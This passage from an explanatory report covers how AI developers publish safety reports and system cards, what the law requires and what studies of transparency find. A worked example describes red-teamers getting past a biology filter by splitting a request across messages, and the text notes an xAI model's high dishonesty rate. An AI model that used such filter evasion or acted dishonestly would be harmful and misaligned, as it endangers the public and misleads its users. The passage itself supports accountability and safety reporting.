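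Anthropic clarified in April that it remains free to pause. On November 30, it paused the general release of new advanced models and delayed the start of its next model's training from November to January, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. It also introduced a 14-day wait before it uses a newly trained model for research on later ones. Chief executive Dario Amodei called the training delay proactive and said no particular risk had prompted it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he wants the industry to slow down but rejects a general halt to AI development as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might get ahead.

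Amodei argues that a leading company can pull its competitors towards better safety practices. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi replies that it also pulls them into a faster race, and that Anthropic's own standards are still far too low to justify that.

The November pause shows that a company can stop without having promised to, but if Anthropic had decided not to, outsiders would have had no commitment to hold it to. OpenAI, which says its own September pause put it at a real competitive disadvantage, now wants shared standards so that cautious companies don't fall behind. Its proposal, described in the Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*, would require developers to show that they have sufficient safeguards before their models pass each successive level of general ability. At the first level, the main question would be whether people can still monitor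 the model.

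## Why developers publish, and why they hold back

Developers published system cards for years before any law required them to, but in 2025 Google, OpenAI and xAI each released a prominent model without one. Publishing takes time, helps rivals and gives critics material. Companies still publish for several reasons, some much stronger than others.

### Promises to governments

In July 2023 seven companies, including Google, Meta and OpenAI, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, one of which was to publish a report on every significant new public release. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) lists what the reports should include: safety evaluations, important limitations, effects on risks such as bias, and the results of adversarial testing. But companies had to disclose tests of dangerous capabilities only as far as this was "responsible". The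 commitment also covered only models more powerful overall than the current industry frontier, so a company could release a popular model slightly behind the leader without publishing a report. Eight more companies signed in September, under a version that compared each new model with the company's own best, and Apple joined in 2024.

In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies, this time including xAI, made further commitments to the British and South Korean governments. According to AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), they would publish safety frameworks, report their models' capabilities and limitations, and explain what part outsiders play in assessing risk. They could withhold information if publishing it would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit", but should still share it with trusted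 bodies such as their home governments. Neither set of commitments included a deadline for reporting on a new model or a penalty for failing to report.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored the 16 White House signatories on 30 yes-or-no questions, using what the companies had published by the end of 2024. The average was 53 per cent. OpenAI came first with 83 per cent, although it got no credit for reporting limitations or appropriate uses, and Apple came last with 13 per cent. The July 2023 signatories averaged 69 per cent and the September signatories 45 per cent. The promises may have had some effect, but the July signatories included the largest frontier developers, which might have published as much without promising to. The study can't separate the two explanations. It gave no credit for anything a company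 did privately, and the White House had created no mechanism to check.

### Three releases without a report

Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available to everyone on March 25, 2025, and called it the leader on common benchmarks. On April 2 it told Fortune that a safety report was "forthcoming" (Nolan and Kahn, 2025, *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*). According to the timeline in PauseAI's *Open Letter Background Information*, Google's head of product for Gemini gave TechCrunch a different explanation the next day, saying that the company considered the release "experimental". Google published a six-page model card about three weeks after the release and a longer report in late June.

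In August, 60 British lawmakers signed an open letter, published by the campaign group PauseAI, that accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google replied that it was keeping them and that outside testers, including AISI, had examined the model. But Google also told TIME that AISI had received the model only after its release (*60 U.K. lawmakers accuse Google of breaking AI safety pledge*). Much of the dispute depends on what counts as a release. The lawmakers wanted Google to define deployment as the moment the public can use a model (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*). That definition would cover publicly available models that Google labels "experimental".

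OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a system card, saying the model was "not a frontier model", according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI ships GPT-4.1 without a safety report* (2025). OpenAI's reasoning models did better on many benchmarks, so the explanation fits the narrow scope of the 2023 promise. But a less capable model can still have weaker safeguards. The security company SplxAI ran more than 1,000 simulated cases and found GPT-4.1 three times as likely as the older GPT-4o to go off topic and allow deliberate misuse, CyberScoop reported. SplxAI has a commercial interest in such findings, but without a system card, readers could not compare them with OpenAI's own results.

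In July 2025, xAI released Grok 4 without a system card (Nolan, 2025, *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*). According to Futurism, an OpenAI safety researcher complained that it was unclear whether xAI had done any safety training.

All three companies have since published fuller accounts of their models. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) covers malicious use and loss of control, and reports tests related to weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. For Gemini 3 Pro, Google published a short model card, a separate safety report and a supplement on methods. Samadi (2026), in *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims*, warns that readers may see only the short card while the more demanding evidence is in other documents. Google divided its reporting similarly for Gemini 4 Argon. OpenAI keeps its system cards on a dedicated site, though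 for some models, such as GPT-5.2, it issues only an update. California law now requires a report at or before deployment, so developers can no longer describe the report for a covered model as "forthcoming" when they deploy it.

### Customers, investors and other audiences

Business customers seem to get more information than consumers do. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 items, and the top three (IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs) all sell mainly to businesses, perhaps because corporate buyers demand documents before they sign a contract. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI ranked in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that these companies want to avoid a very low rank but have little to gain from a high one. A high score doesn't mean that a company publishes its worst red-team results, because many of the items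 concern training data, energy use and other matters unrelated to severe risk.

There is less evidence that investors care. Bacon (2025), an analyst at S&P Global, reports that xAI announced a $10 billion funding round in the same month it released Grok 4. Investors may have agreed to the deal before the launch, so the timing is not conclusive, but it does not support the idea that they punish missing reports.

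Scientific credit gives developers more reason to publish new tests than repeat runs of old ones. Other researchers can use and cite a new test, but they have much less reason to cite a repeat run, even if it bears more directly on whether a model is safe to release. Google released a 45-page paper on testing models for stealth and situational awareness alongside a 17-page model card, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025).

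Companies may also publish to influence future rules. The White House commitments were to last until regulation covered the same issues, and someone interviewed for Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* called them a foundation for work with policymakers. California's SB 53 later took a similar approach. Its July 2025 draft required developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risk but set no particular standards for doing so, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025). That suited companies that already published frameworks, though several technology trade groups opposed the draft.

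Employees can embarrass a company that hides too much. OpenAI published its full whistleblowing policy only after the press revealed its restrictive non-disparagement terms, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025). Exposure can therefore force a company to publish a staff policy, but it is harder to establish whether employees' expectations have ever forced one to publish a test result, because employees and managers usually argue about this in private.

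### Why the market doesn't punish silence

In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each showed how a market could make companies disclose bad news without a law requiring it. In their models, a seller knows the quality of its product and may stay silent, but cannot lie, because buyers can easily check its claims or a court would punish false ones. Buyers then treat silence as a bad sign.

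Suppose five developers sell assistants to banks. If banks knew how good each developer's safeguards were, they would pay one developer 100,000 dollars a year and the others 80,000, 60,000, 40,000 and 20,000. Banks know these five values but not which developer has which. If nobody publishes, every developer receives the average, 60,000 dollars. The best two can get more by publishing, so they do. Banks then pay the remaining three their average value, 40,000, so the developer worth 60,000 publishes too. The average for the last two is 30,000, so the developer worth 40,000 also publishes. Only the developer worth 20,000 stays silent, and banks can identify it as the worst because the other four have published.

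This unravelling can stop early if disclosure is expensive. Suppose each report costs 25,000 dollars a year. The best developer still publishes, because it keeps 75,000 dollars, which is more than 60,000. The other four are then worth 50,000 on average, so the second-best publishes and keeps 55,000. The remaining three are worth 40,000 on average. The best of them, worth 60,000, would keep only 35,000 if it published, so it stays silent and the banks can't distinguish it from the worst.

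For model safety, the cost of a report matters less than the other assumptions. Banks can't repeat most tests for severe risk, and Wan and colleagues found that companies often give outsiders too little detail to reproduce their evaluations. A developer with poor safeguards can therefore publish a reassuring report that looks much like an honest one.

Buyers also have little reason to pay for protection against harm to other people. A bank wants an assistant that won't leak its records, but it may pay almost nothing extra for one that won't help a stranger make a pathogen. If a model with the best safeguards sold for only 1,000 dollars more than one with the worst, that difference alone wouldn't justify spending 25,000 dollars on a report.

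The theory also assumes that buyers know the seller has the information. A developer that says nothing about biological weapons may have found a serious problem, or may never have tested for one. If buyers can't tell which, a developer with bad results can pass for one that never tested, and a developer that expects bad results has a reason not to test. Safety also can't be measured on a single scale, so a company can publish good results on cyberattacks and leave out manipulation, and many readers won't notice.

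The theory fits capabilities much better. Customers pay for them, and anyone with access to a model can run a public benchmark. Wang and colleagues found that all 16 companies reported capabilities, and they attribute this to market forces.

### Good and bad reasons to withhold

The strongest reason for secrecy is that some details would help an attacker. A working jailbreak stays useful until the developer fixes it, and may work on other companies' models after that. Instructions for making a pathogen, if accurate, remain dangerous indefinitely. But companies can stretch this reason too far. Wang and colleagues found that 11 of the 16 companies had published nothing about protecting model weights that earned credit. Yet each of the three requirements was met by at least one company, which suggests that the others could say more without helping thieves.

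Trade secrets justify withholding a training method that a rival could copy, and perhaps the sources of training data. But a developer could disclose how much of a test its model had already seen in training without revealing the rest of its data, so trade secrecy is not a good reason to hide that figure. No company in the transparency index disclosed it adequately.

Speed is a weaker reason for holding back. Google said it had tested Gemini 2.5 Pro before release, so it had some results at launch. A full report takes time to write after testing ends, but managers need a summary of the evidence to decide whether to release the model, and the developer could publish a version of that summary at launch. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, quoted by Nolan and Kahn, argued that companies unable to keep their own reporting promises are releasing models too quickly.

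Developers can fairly object that repeating a long report for every small update is expensive. The California draft allowed them to reuse an earlier answer if its rationale had not materially changed. Reusing an answer saves work only if the developer has checked that the old results still apply to the new model.

Legal exposure can discourage developers from publishing the most useful statements, because these are also the easiest to hold against them. In August 2025 xAI published a framework that allowed a dishonesty rate of up to 50 per cent on one test. The critical post *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* points out that xAI released Grok Code Fast 1 a week later with a model card giving the rate as 71.9 per cent. xAI argued that this was not a serious concern because it expected people to use the model for coding rather than as a general assistant. Outsiders could see the breach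 only because xAI had published both the limit and the result. A cautious lawyer might recommend vaguer wording next time. Fear of liability is a good reason to check claims and state their uncertainty, but not to omit bad results, which are the ones readers most need.

A developer can often withhold the sensitive part and publish the rest:

| Content | Reason to withhold it | What the developer can still publish |
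|---|---|---|
| A working jailbreak | Attackers could copy it | The number of attempts and successes, and whether a repair held |
| A model's answers about pathogens | They could help someone cause mass harm | The experts' ratings and the conditions of the test |
| Training data and methods | Rivals could copy them | The overlap between training data and test questions |
| Analysis still under way at launch | It may contain errors | The results behind the release decision, and a date for the rest |
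| Repeat results for a small update | Rewriting them adds cost but little information | A link to the old results, and the reason they still apply |
| A result that breaches the company's own limit | None that is sound, though details of an attack may need protection | The result, the limit and the reason for going ahead |

The California draft had a similar rule for redactions. Developers could remove text to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but they had to keep the full version for five years and, as far as they safely could, describe what kind of material they had removed and why. Readers would then at least know that something was missing, which they could not tell from a report that left out the subject.

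## Writing the report

California's SB 53 requires only seven basic facts in a frontier developer's public report, plus four summaries if the developer is large. Under the EU Code of Practice, developers must give the AI Office a fuller document, the Model Report. The California entries below follow the enacted text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), and the EU entry draws on the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

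| Report | What it must contain |
|---|---|
| SB 53, every frontier developer | The developer's website; a way for people to contact the developer; the release date; the languages the model supports; the types of output it produces; its intended uses; general restrictions or conditions on use |
| SB 53, large frontier developers, in addition | Summaries of the catastrophic-risk assessments made under the developer's own framework; their results; the extent to which third-party evaluators took part; other steps taken to follow the framework |
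| EU Code, Model Report | A description of the model and how the developer intends it to behave; how the developer identified and analysed systemic (large-scale) risks; its safeguards; its reasons for going ahead; outside evaluations; material changes in the risks |

A smaller frontier developer can therefore comply with SB 53 without mentioning any safety tests. A large one must summarise its assessments, but the law doesn't set a length or level of detail. The duty covers only catastrophic risk, roughly the risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than a billion dollars of damage. If the company behind the hypothetical biology model were large enough, its report would have to cover its pathogen tests, but probably not its tests of whether a malicious web page can steal one customer's data. The developer may put the required information in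 a system card, and the law encourages it to include more.

The two regimes also differ on outside testers. A large developer in California must disclose how far third parties were involved, but it doesn't have to involve any. According to the Future of Life Institute (2025), signatories of the EU Code must bring in qualified independent evaluators unless the model has already proved comparably safe or they can't find any after reasonable efforts. They must also give those evaluators adequate access, which may include the model's internals, its chain of thought and the version with the fewest safeguards.

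GovAI's *Requirements for Model Specifications in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* explains that the Model Report must include a specification of how the developer intends the model to operate. OpenAI and Anthropic already publish such documents. A regulator can use the specification to tell whether a strange answer in a test record is a fault or what the developer intended.

### Reporting a chemical or biological test

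SB 53 doesn't tell developers how to describe a test. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) propose a standard for reporting on benchmarks that measure a model's chemical and biological abilities. They consulted 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies, and chose 28 items for it, in six groups. A developer earns half a point for giving the minimum information on an item and a full point for giving nearly everything the standard asks for.

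| Group | What the developer should state |
|---|---|
| Relevance to a threat (3 items) | The ability the test measures and who might misuse it; which scores would suggest that the model has or lacks the ability; a sample question and answer |
| Construction and grading (9) | The number of questions; the answer format and scoring; who wrote the answer key and how they checked it. For human graders: who they were, how they graded and how well they agreed. For an automated grader: which model it was, its instructions, and whether anyone checked it against people or another grader |
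| Elicitation (3) | The exact model version; the safeguards in force and any attempts to get round them; the prompts, tools and computing used to bring out the model's full ability |
| Performance (3) | Average or best scores; the uncertainty and the number of runs; results under other conditions |
| Baseline (5) | With a human comparison: who took the test, how they scored, and what time and help they had. Without one: the reason, and another point of comparison |
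| Interpretation (5) | The conclusion about risk and the evidence for it; what would have changed that conclusion; a forecast for the coming months; how long staff had to consider the results before release; notable disagreements |

In one example that McCaslin and colleagues invented, a developer registers in advance that a score below 60 per cent, the level of science undergraduates, on a laboratory troubleshooting test would be strong evidence that the model lacks expert ability. A higher score would only call for more testing, because multiple-choice questions are easier than laboratory work.

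In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025), Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, who had all helped write STREAM, applied the standard to three reports from spring 2025, on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They sent draft assessments to the companies for comment. The models are now old, but the cases show why small details matter.

Anthropic described a private set of 33 questions as testing knowledge of biological weapons and of specific steps towards making them. Readers couldn't tell from that description whether the model had to recall facts or plan a project. A sample question, with the pathogen's name blacked out, would have made clear which.

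A test's answer format can hide progress. On a virology test with one correct choice per question, o3 scored 59 per cent, the same as the older o1. When SecureBio, which designed the test, later required both models to select every correct choice, o3 scored 44 per cent and o1 scored 35 per cent.

Scores also depend on the set-up. A low score may only mean that the model refused to answer, so McCaslin and colleagues want developers to disclose how far refusals affected the test. But removing safeguards can also make a model less capable. In two tests in one of OpenAI's reports, the version with safeguards did better than the version without, which is a reason to test both. In another of the invented examples, a model averages 47.3 per cent under standard conditions and 63.7 per cent with better supporting software, more computing and the best of five answers. If the developer publishes only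 the lower figure, readers will underestimate what the model can do, even though the figure is accurate.

Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with other Gemini models, so readers could see that it had improved but not whether it was dangerous. Reed and colleagues added published scores for human experts to the comparison. The model beat the experts on three of the six tests and plausibly matched them on the other three, though the experts had taken a harder version of the virology test.

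Reed and colleagues compared reports on 23 criteria. Sixteen were at least partly met by at least one report, and eight of those were fully met by at least one. No report met the other seven, which included giving a sample question, full details of elicitation and the results that would have changed the developer's conclusion. Individual tests met fewer criteria. OpenAI's and Anthropic's best-documented tests each at least partly met 11, and Google's met five. The researchers had the impression that reporting was becoming more detailed.

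STREAM grades only the description of a test, so a developer could earn full marks for a badly designed one. It also counts only what appears in a single document, so the developer must repeat a benchmark's human scores even if its designers have published them elsewhere. McCaslin and colleagues say that many items take only a few sentences, and they supply a three-page template, but a developer with a dozen benchmarks would still have a long appendix to write. That work seems worthwhile for tests that support a claim about mass harm, but not for minor ones. The standard partly allows for this by giving a developer full credit on one item for saying that a test contributed little to its conclusion.

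The standard does not fully cover red teaming or uplift studies, although much of it applies to them. For uplift studies, McCaslin and colleagues recommend that developers explain how they chose the task and how it differs from the real threat, for example because participants made something harmless or had only a few days to learn.

### Who ran the test, and under what conditions

A reader might know exactly how testers reached a score and still not know that they had two days, or that they hoped for another contract. Staufer, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Audit Cards*, propose that reports cover these circumstances as well. An audit card can be a separate document or a section of a system card, and has six headings:

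- who the testers are, including their expertise and background;
- what they tested, for what purpose, and what would make the result obsolete;
- how they ran the test and interpreted the scores;
- what access, time, computing and money they had;
- how the developer chose and paid them;
- who reviewed the work, and how readers can send corrections.

Under each heading, the writer should also justify the choices made and state assumptions and limitations. If testers worry about their privacy, the writer can describe their backgrounds as a group.

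Staufer and colleagues scored 20 reports, published by developers and outside testers between 2023 and early 2025, on a scale from 0 (no information) to 2 (comprehensive information). The average was 0.86. Reports did fairly well on what the testers had examined (1.25) and badly on access and resources (0.35). The lowest score, 0.15, was for how testers were selected and paid. Only three reports included any such information, mostly about people who had supplied a human baseline. None of the 20 reports described what would make its results obsolete.

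The scale is coarse and measures only disclosure. A developer can get full marks for review by admitting that nobody reviewed the work and explaining why. The researchers also interviewed 10 experts, one of whom suggested that report writers leave out details about testers because they lack time or think the technical description is enough. Staufer and colleagues acknowledge that a completed card may be inaccurate, but a specific statement about who paid the testers gives an investigator something to check.

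### One result, written twice

In the earlier example, two of the six biologists got past the biology product's filter, the engineers repaired it, and nobody got through in the retest. The company could report this in two sentences:

> Outside biology experts red-teamed the model extensively before launch. We addressed the issues they found, and the model now robustly refuses dangerous requests.

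A reader would not learn from this that a third of the testers succeeded, or that the evidence for the repair is that six people tried to break it and failed. The entry below reports the same events. It borrows from STREAM and audit cards, and its version numbers and conversation counts are invented.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Threat | A biology graduate working alone seeks practical help with making a dangerous pathogen. Testers used a harmless stand-in. |
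| Model version | Model 2.1 in both rounds, identical to the released model. Filter A in the first round; filter B in the retest and at release. |
| Safeguards | On: refusal training, filter and account controls. Off: account monitoring, which starts at launch. |
| Testers | Six outside biologists. The company chose them and paid each 1,000 dollars a day, whatever they found. |
| Hours | 336 in the first round and 144 in the retest |
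| Attempts | 480 conversations in the first round and 210 in the retest |
| Definition of success | The tester judges that the product removed a serious obstacle for the graduate. The product fails if two testers independently succeed. Managers agreed this before testing began. |
| Result | Two of six testers succeeded (33 per cent, 95 per cent interval 4 to 78), in 14 conversations. The product failed. |
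| Fix | Filter A read each message separately, so testers spread the request over several. Filter B reads the whole conversation. |
| Retest | The same testers repeated the attack and tried new ones. None of the six succeeded (95 per cent upper bound 39 per cent). |
| Limitations | Testers judged their own attempts. All conversations were in English. Six people are too few to rule out a substantial risk. |
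| Decision | Because evidence for the fix is thin, only verified institutions get advanced laboratory help. |
| Withheld | The stand-in task, the testers' messages and the model's answers, because they could help someone repeat the attack. A government institute holds the full records. |

The choice of unit matters most in the "Result" row. The rate per tester is closer to what the reader needs to know than the rate per conversation, even though its interval is very wide. The company could truthfully have written that 97 per cent of attempts failed, since only 14 of 480 conversations (2.9 per cent) succeeded.

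In the "Limitations" row, the company admits something it might have preferred to leave out, that each biologist graded their own attack. A tester may overrate an answer they worked hard to get, or miss the danger in it. STREAM asks whether graders knew which answers came from a model. The equivalent here would be to have a second biologist read the transcripts without knowing the first one's assessment.

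Vaguer wording, which a cautious lawyer might prefer, is also risky. SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them in good faith and they were reasonable in the circumstances. A developer would find it hard to defend "robustly refuses" when its own files record an upper bound of 39 per cent.

### Removing sensitive material

The enacted SB 53 kept the draft's rule that developers may redact their reports to protect secrets or security but must describe what they removed and why. It also lets them redact text to comply with other laws. They may not redact text just to avoid embarrassment, so the company could remove the messages that got past the filter but not the fact that they got past it.

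A useful redaction shows readers what kind of text was removed and how much. In a sample answer written for STREAM, the pathogen's name is blacked out and a note says that four protocol steps of about 600 words are missing. Readers can't follow the protocol, but they can see that the model gave a long, detailed answer to a hard question. The biology company could write, "We removed 14 conversations, about 40 pages, because they show how to get past the filter." If it wrote only "some details omitted for safety", readers couldn't tell whether it had removed one prompt or an entire failed test.

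It is easiest to write the full version first and cut the public version from it, keeping the same headings and numbering so that anyone entitled to see both can compare them line by line. A company that writes the public version first may never record the sensitive parts properly, and would then have little to show a regulator who asked for them.

Who sees the full version depends on the jurisdiction. SB 53's redaction rule requires the developer to keep the original but doesn't require sending it to anyone. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they set, large developers send California's Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments, but these concern models used inside the company. In the EU, the AI Office receives the Model Report and the public may see only a summary. METR's (2025) template for developers following the Code includes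 a promise to publish such summaries "as necessary".

STREAM offers another way to support a claim when its details are too dangerous to publish. The developer shows the details to an independent body, such as a government AI security institute, and includes that body's statement in the report. Reed and colleagues suggest this for elicitation methods, which could help attackers or competitors. The independent body would check that the testers followed best practice and publicly confirm it.

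The value of such a statement depends on how specific it is. "The institute read all 690 conversations and agrees that 14 met the definition of success" would strengthen the sample entry a good deal. "We consulted the institute" would add almost nothing, since the institute might have disagreed. The developer should also disclose who chose the outside body and whether the developer paid it, for the same reasons that an audit card includes these details about testers.

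### Release day and afterwards

SB 53 requires a developer to publish the report by the time it deploys the model. Giving outsiders access mainly so that they can evaluate the model doesn't count as deployment, and neither does using it inside the company. A developer can therefore finish its tests before it has to publish, but it has to leave time to think about the results.

The sample test plan leaves staff no time to consider the results, because its repeat attacks end in week 12, when the biology company wants to start selling. A report that followed STREAM would reveal this, since one item covers how long staff had to consider the results. In McCaslin and colleagues' example, staff have two weeks to discuss the results and make a recommendation, and the model goes on sale ten days later. The biology company could start writing in week 1 and add results as they arrive, but it would still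 need to delay the launch or shorten the tests.

California requires a new report when a developer deploys a "substantially modified" version of a released model. The law largely lets developers decide what that phrase means, but a large developer's safety framework must describe how it decides whether a modification counts as substantial. Readers who want to know why an update came without a report have to consult that framework.

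A model can also become riskier without changing, for example when someone publishes a working jailbreak or builds better tools around it. SB 53's duty to publish a new transparency report depends on changes to the model. In the EU, developers must update the Model Report as risks evolve, and the Code (European Commission, 2025) stresses the importance of continuously assessing whether safeguards work. STREAM also asks developers to forecast how much better the model might perform within three to six months as people find new ways to use it. For models with public weights, the forecast should cover 12 to 24 months, since the developer can't take the weights back.

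Staufer and colleagues found obsolescence criteria in none of the 20 reports, but adding them to the sample entry would take one more row. For the biology model, the company could write there that the result lapses if it retrains the model, replaces filter B, adds a language or opens advanced laboratory help to everyone, or if a new jailbreak works against the model. When any of these happens, the company should mark the old entry as out of date on the day it finds out, even if the new test will take weeks. It should also leave the old text in place with a dated note of what changed, so that a laboratory that bought access based on the first version can see which of its assumptions no longer hold.

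## What published reports reveal and omit

System cards contain more bad news than one might expect from companies describing their own products. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model refused malicious requests least often among several models tested on writing code or operating a computer by themselves. Anthropic ran this test without the extra safeguards that customers' versions have. In long conversations, Opus 5.5 handled the topic of biological weapons better than its predecessor, but handled surveillance and influence operations worse. Three weeks earlier, in the card for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic had rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models "low" instead of "very low", citing recent incidents in cybersecurity evaluations.

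Because a few frank passages don't show what developers usually leave out, researchers have checked large numbers of documents against fixed lists of topics, and one has compared successive versions of the same documents.

### Scores for transparency

Wan and colleagues found that the average score on their transparency index fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, close to the first edition's average of 37 in 2023. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Companies were especially secretive about training data and computing.

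The fall in scores may exaggerate how secretive companies have become, because the researchers changed three things between the 2024 and 2025 editions. They rewrote many of the indicators. They scored Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time, and all three did worse than the 2024 average. They also had to search for some public information themselves, with help from AI agents, because six of the 13 companies submitted no report for the index in 2025. Every company had submitted one in 2024, and those scored in both 2023 and 2024 used theirs to publish new facts on 16.6 indicators on average.

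Mistral was one of the six companies that refused to take part, which may explain part of its 37-point fall. But Meta submitted a report and still lost 29 points. OpenAI lost 14, Google 6, Anthropic 5 and Amazon 2. The clearest evidence of a real decline, which doesn't depend on scoring, is that AI21 Labs, one of the top three companies, disclosed the computing, energy and carbon emissions behind its model in 2024 but not in 2025.

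*AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) covered a much wider range of developers. It examined 100 model cards from Hugging Face and recorded whether each card covered each of 11 topics in detail, mentioned it briefly or left it out. More than 90 per cent of the cards included the model's architecture, computing requirements and performance scores. About 65 per cent included something on safety evaluation, and about 60 per cent covered bias and uses to avoid, often superficially. According to a caption in the paper, coverage of safety-critical topics often falls below 50 per cent, but the only figure that low in the text is about 20 per cent, for interpretability (how far people can explain what goes on inside the model). The better-supported finding is that most cards mention safety but few discuss it in depth.

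The cards also used 947 different section headings. Information about how to use a model appeared under 97 of them. A regulator comparing one topic across all 100 cards would first have to find where each developer had put it.

In a separate exercise costing less than three dollars, Mamirov and colleagues had three language models search public documents on 50 models and vote on how completely developers had covered each topic. Companies including xAI, Microsoft and Anthropic scored about 80 per cent, while most others scored below 60. Developers lost the most marks for omitting evaluations of deception, hallucination and child safety. The scoring gives 45 per cent of the marks to safety evaluations and critical risks but only 1 per cent to red-team results, so a developer could omit all its red-team results and barely lower its score.

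Anyone can download the trained parameters of an open-weight model. Once people have copied the model, its developer can't monitor them or add a filter, so the model card is one of the few ways left to influence how they use it. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face on January 11, 2026.

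| Document or content | Models that had it |
|---|---|
| A model card of any kind | 99.6% |
| An explicit licence | 85.0% |
| Safety-specific fields | 75.2% |
| A policy on acceptable uses | 21.2% |

The last figure excludes Alibaba's usage policy for its Qwen models, which made up 19.2 per cent of the sample, because neither the cards nor the licences refer to it. Counting the policy would nearly double the share, to about 40 per cent. Excluding it is debatable, but reasonable if the question is what a person who downloads the model will see.

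Chae and colleagues counted safety-related keywords in model cards and found that popular models were no better documented than the rest. The developer mattered more, with Meta and Google using many more of these terms than Qwen. Counting keywords is a crude method because a card gets the same credit for "we did not test for biological weapons" as for a mention of biological weapons in a full test report. The researchers also complain that many safety sections contain only general warnings, such as that the model may produce harmful content, without saying how anyone tested it or which attacks defeat its safeguards. Many cards also don't disclose whether the developer trained the model on another model's output, so users can't tell where its refusal behavior came from.

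### Expert grades

Counting topics doesn't show whether a test is good. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on large-scale risks, instead had seven experts grade nine companies for its *AI Safety Index* (2026), using evidence available up to June 3, 2026. The institute organised the evidence under 37 indicators in six areas and surveyed the companies, five of which responded.

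Anthropic scored highest in the index, with 2.66 on a scale where an A is 4.0, followed by OpenAI with 2.28 and Google DeepMind with 2.01. Meta got 1.32, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. OpenAI's letter grade is a C in the index's table but a C+ in its text.

The reviewers found three gaps in risk assessment at nearly every company. No company had run an uplift trial with human participants on the flagship model under review. Almost none had obtained a truly independent review of its safety evaluations. Google DeepMind and OpenAI offered to pay their outside testers, and other companies disclosed little about whether their testers were independent or free to publish. The companies also gave too little attention to the risks of using models internally.

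The overall grade covers much more than reporting, including lawsuits over users' deaths, military contracts and the treatment of whistleblowers. Even the "information sharing" area gives credit for endorsing a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence, which is a policy position. The experts chose their own weights for the indicators, and the institute keeps their individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't reconstruct how a company got its result.

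xAI's results show how much depends on what a study measures. It scored 14 out of 100 with Wan and colleagues and about 80 per cent with Mamirov and colleagues, and it failed the institute's index. The studies covered different models and dates, but all three results could be correct even for the same documents. A company can keep its training data secret, publish a card that touches on most safety topics, and still test too little to satisfy an expert. One of the institute's reviewers found "gaping holes" in xAI's assessment, including no data on automated AI research.

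### What a missing result means

Companies can reply to all these studies that they may have safety practices they haven't documented publicly. For example, a developer may have run an excellent test and kept the result private, perhaps for a good reason. The Future of Life Institute accepts this point. It can't easily distinguish poor transparency from poor safety work because companies control what they disclose.

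A developer's silence about a test is stronger evidence that it didn't run the test when most developers that do run it publish the results. If 50 of 100 developers have run an uplift trial and 40 of them publish it, 60 developers are silent, and ten of those have run a trial. The chance that a silent developer has run one is then about 17 per cent. If only ten of the 50 publish, 90 developers are silent and 40 of those have run a trial, so the chance rises to 44 per cent. Silence is therefore more worrying on a subject that most competitors report, such as tests for biological weapons, than on one they rarely discuss publicly, such as how much they spend on protecting model weights.

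A report that describes a practice doesn't prove that the company follows it. The institute had to assume that official reports were truthful, which it calls a significant limitation. An unpublished test, even an excellent one, doesn't help a hospital decide whether to buy the model.

### Changes missing from the changelog

A system card usually gives a model's result against a threshold in the developer's safety framework. If the developer moves the threshold between two cards, the same conclusion may mean different things in each. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) measured how often developers' own accounts would alert a reader to such changes.

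Zhu split each framework into commitments and traced them from one version to the next. A change was material if it altered a commitment's scope, its threshold, who must act, how firm the duty was, what the developer would disclose or what would follow from a result. Zhu then looked for each material change in the developer's changelog, marked-up text or announcement. Suppose a framework used to promise tests every three months and now promises them every six. "We now test less often" would announce the change. "We updated our testing schedule" would announce it only partly, because it doesn't give the direction. If the account didn't mention the schedule, the change would be silent. Two rates follow:

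strict rate = (silent changes + partly announced changes) ÷ all material changes

lenient rate = silent changes ÷ all material changes

Zhu collected the frameworks that twelve developers had published after the 2024 Seoul summit, which were all there were. Only seven developers had at least two labelled versions to compare, and one of those, xAI, had published no account of its revisions. The rates therefore cover six developers and eight revisions.

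| Revision | Form of the account | Material changes | Strict rate | Lenient rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 1.0 to 2.0 | List | 79 | 56% | 15% |
| Anthropic, 2.2 to 3.0 | Prose | 86 | 67% | 31% |
| OpenAI, beta to 2 | List | 42 | 57% | 24% |
| Google DeepMind, 2.0 to 3.0 | Prose | 32 | 75% | 41% |
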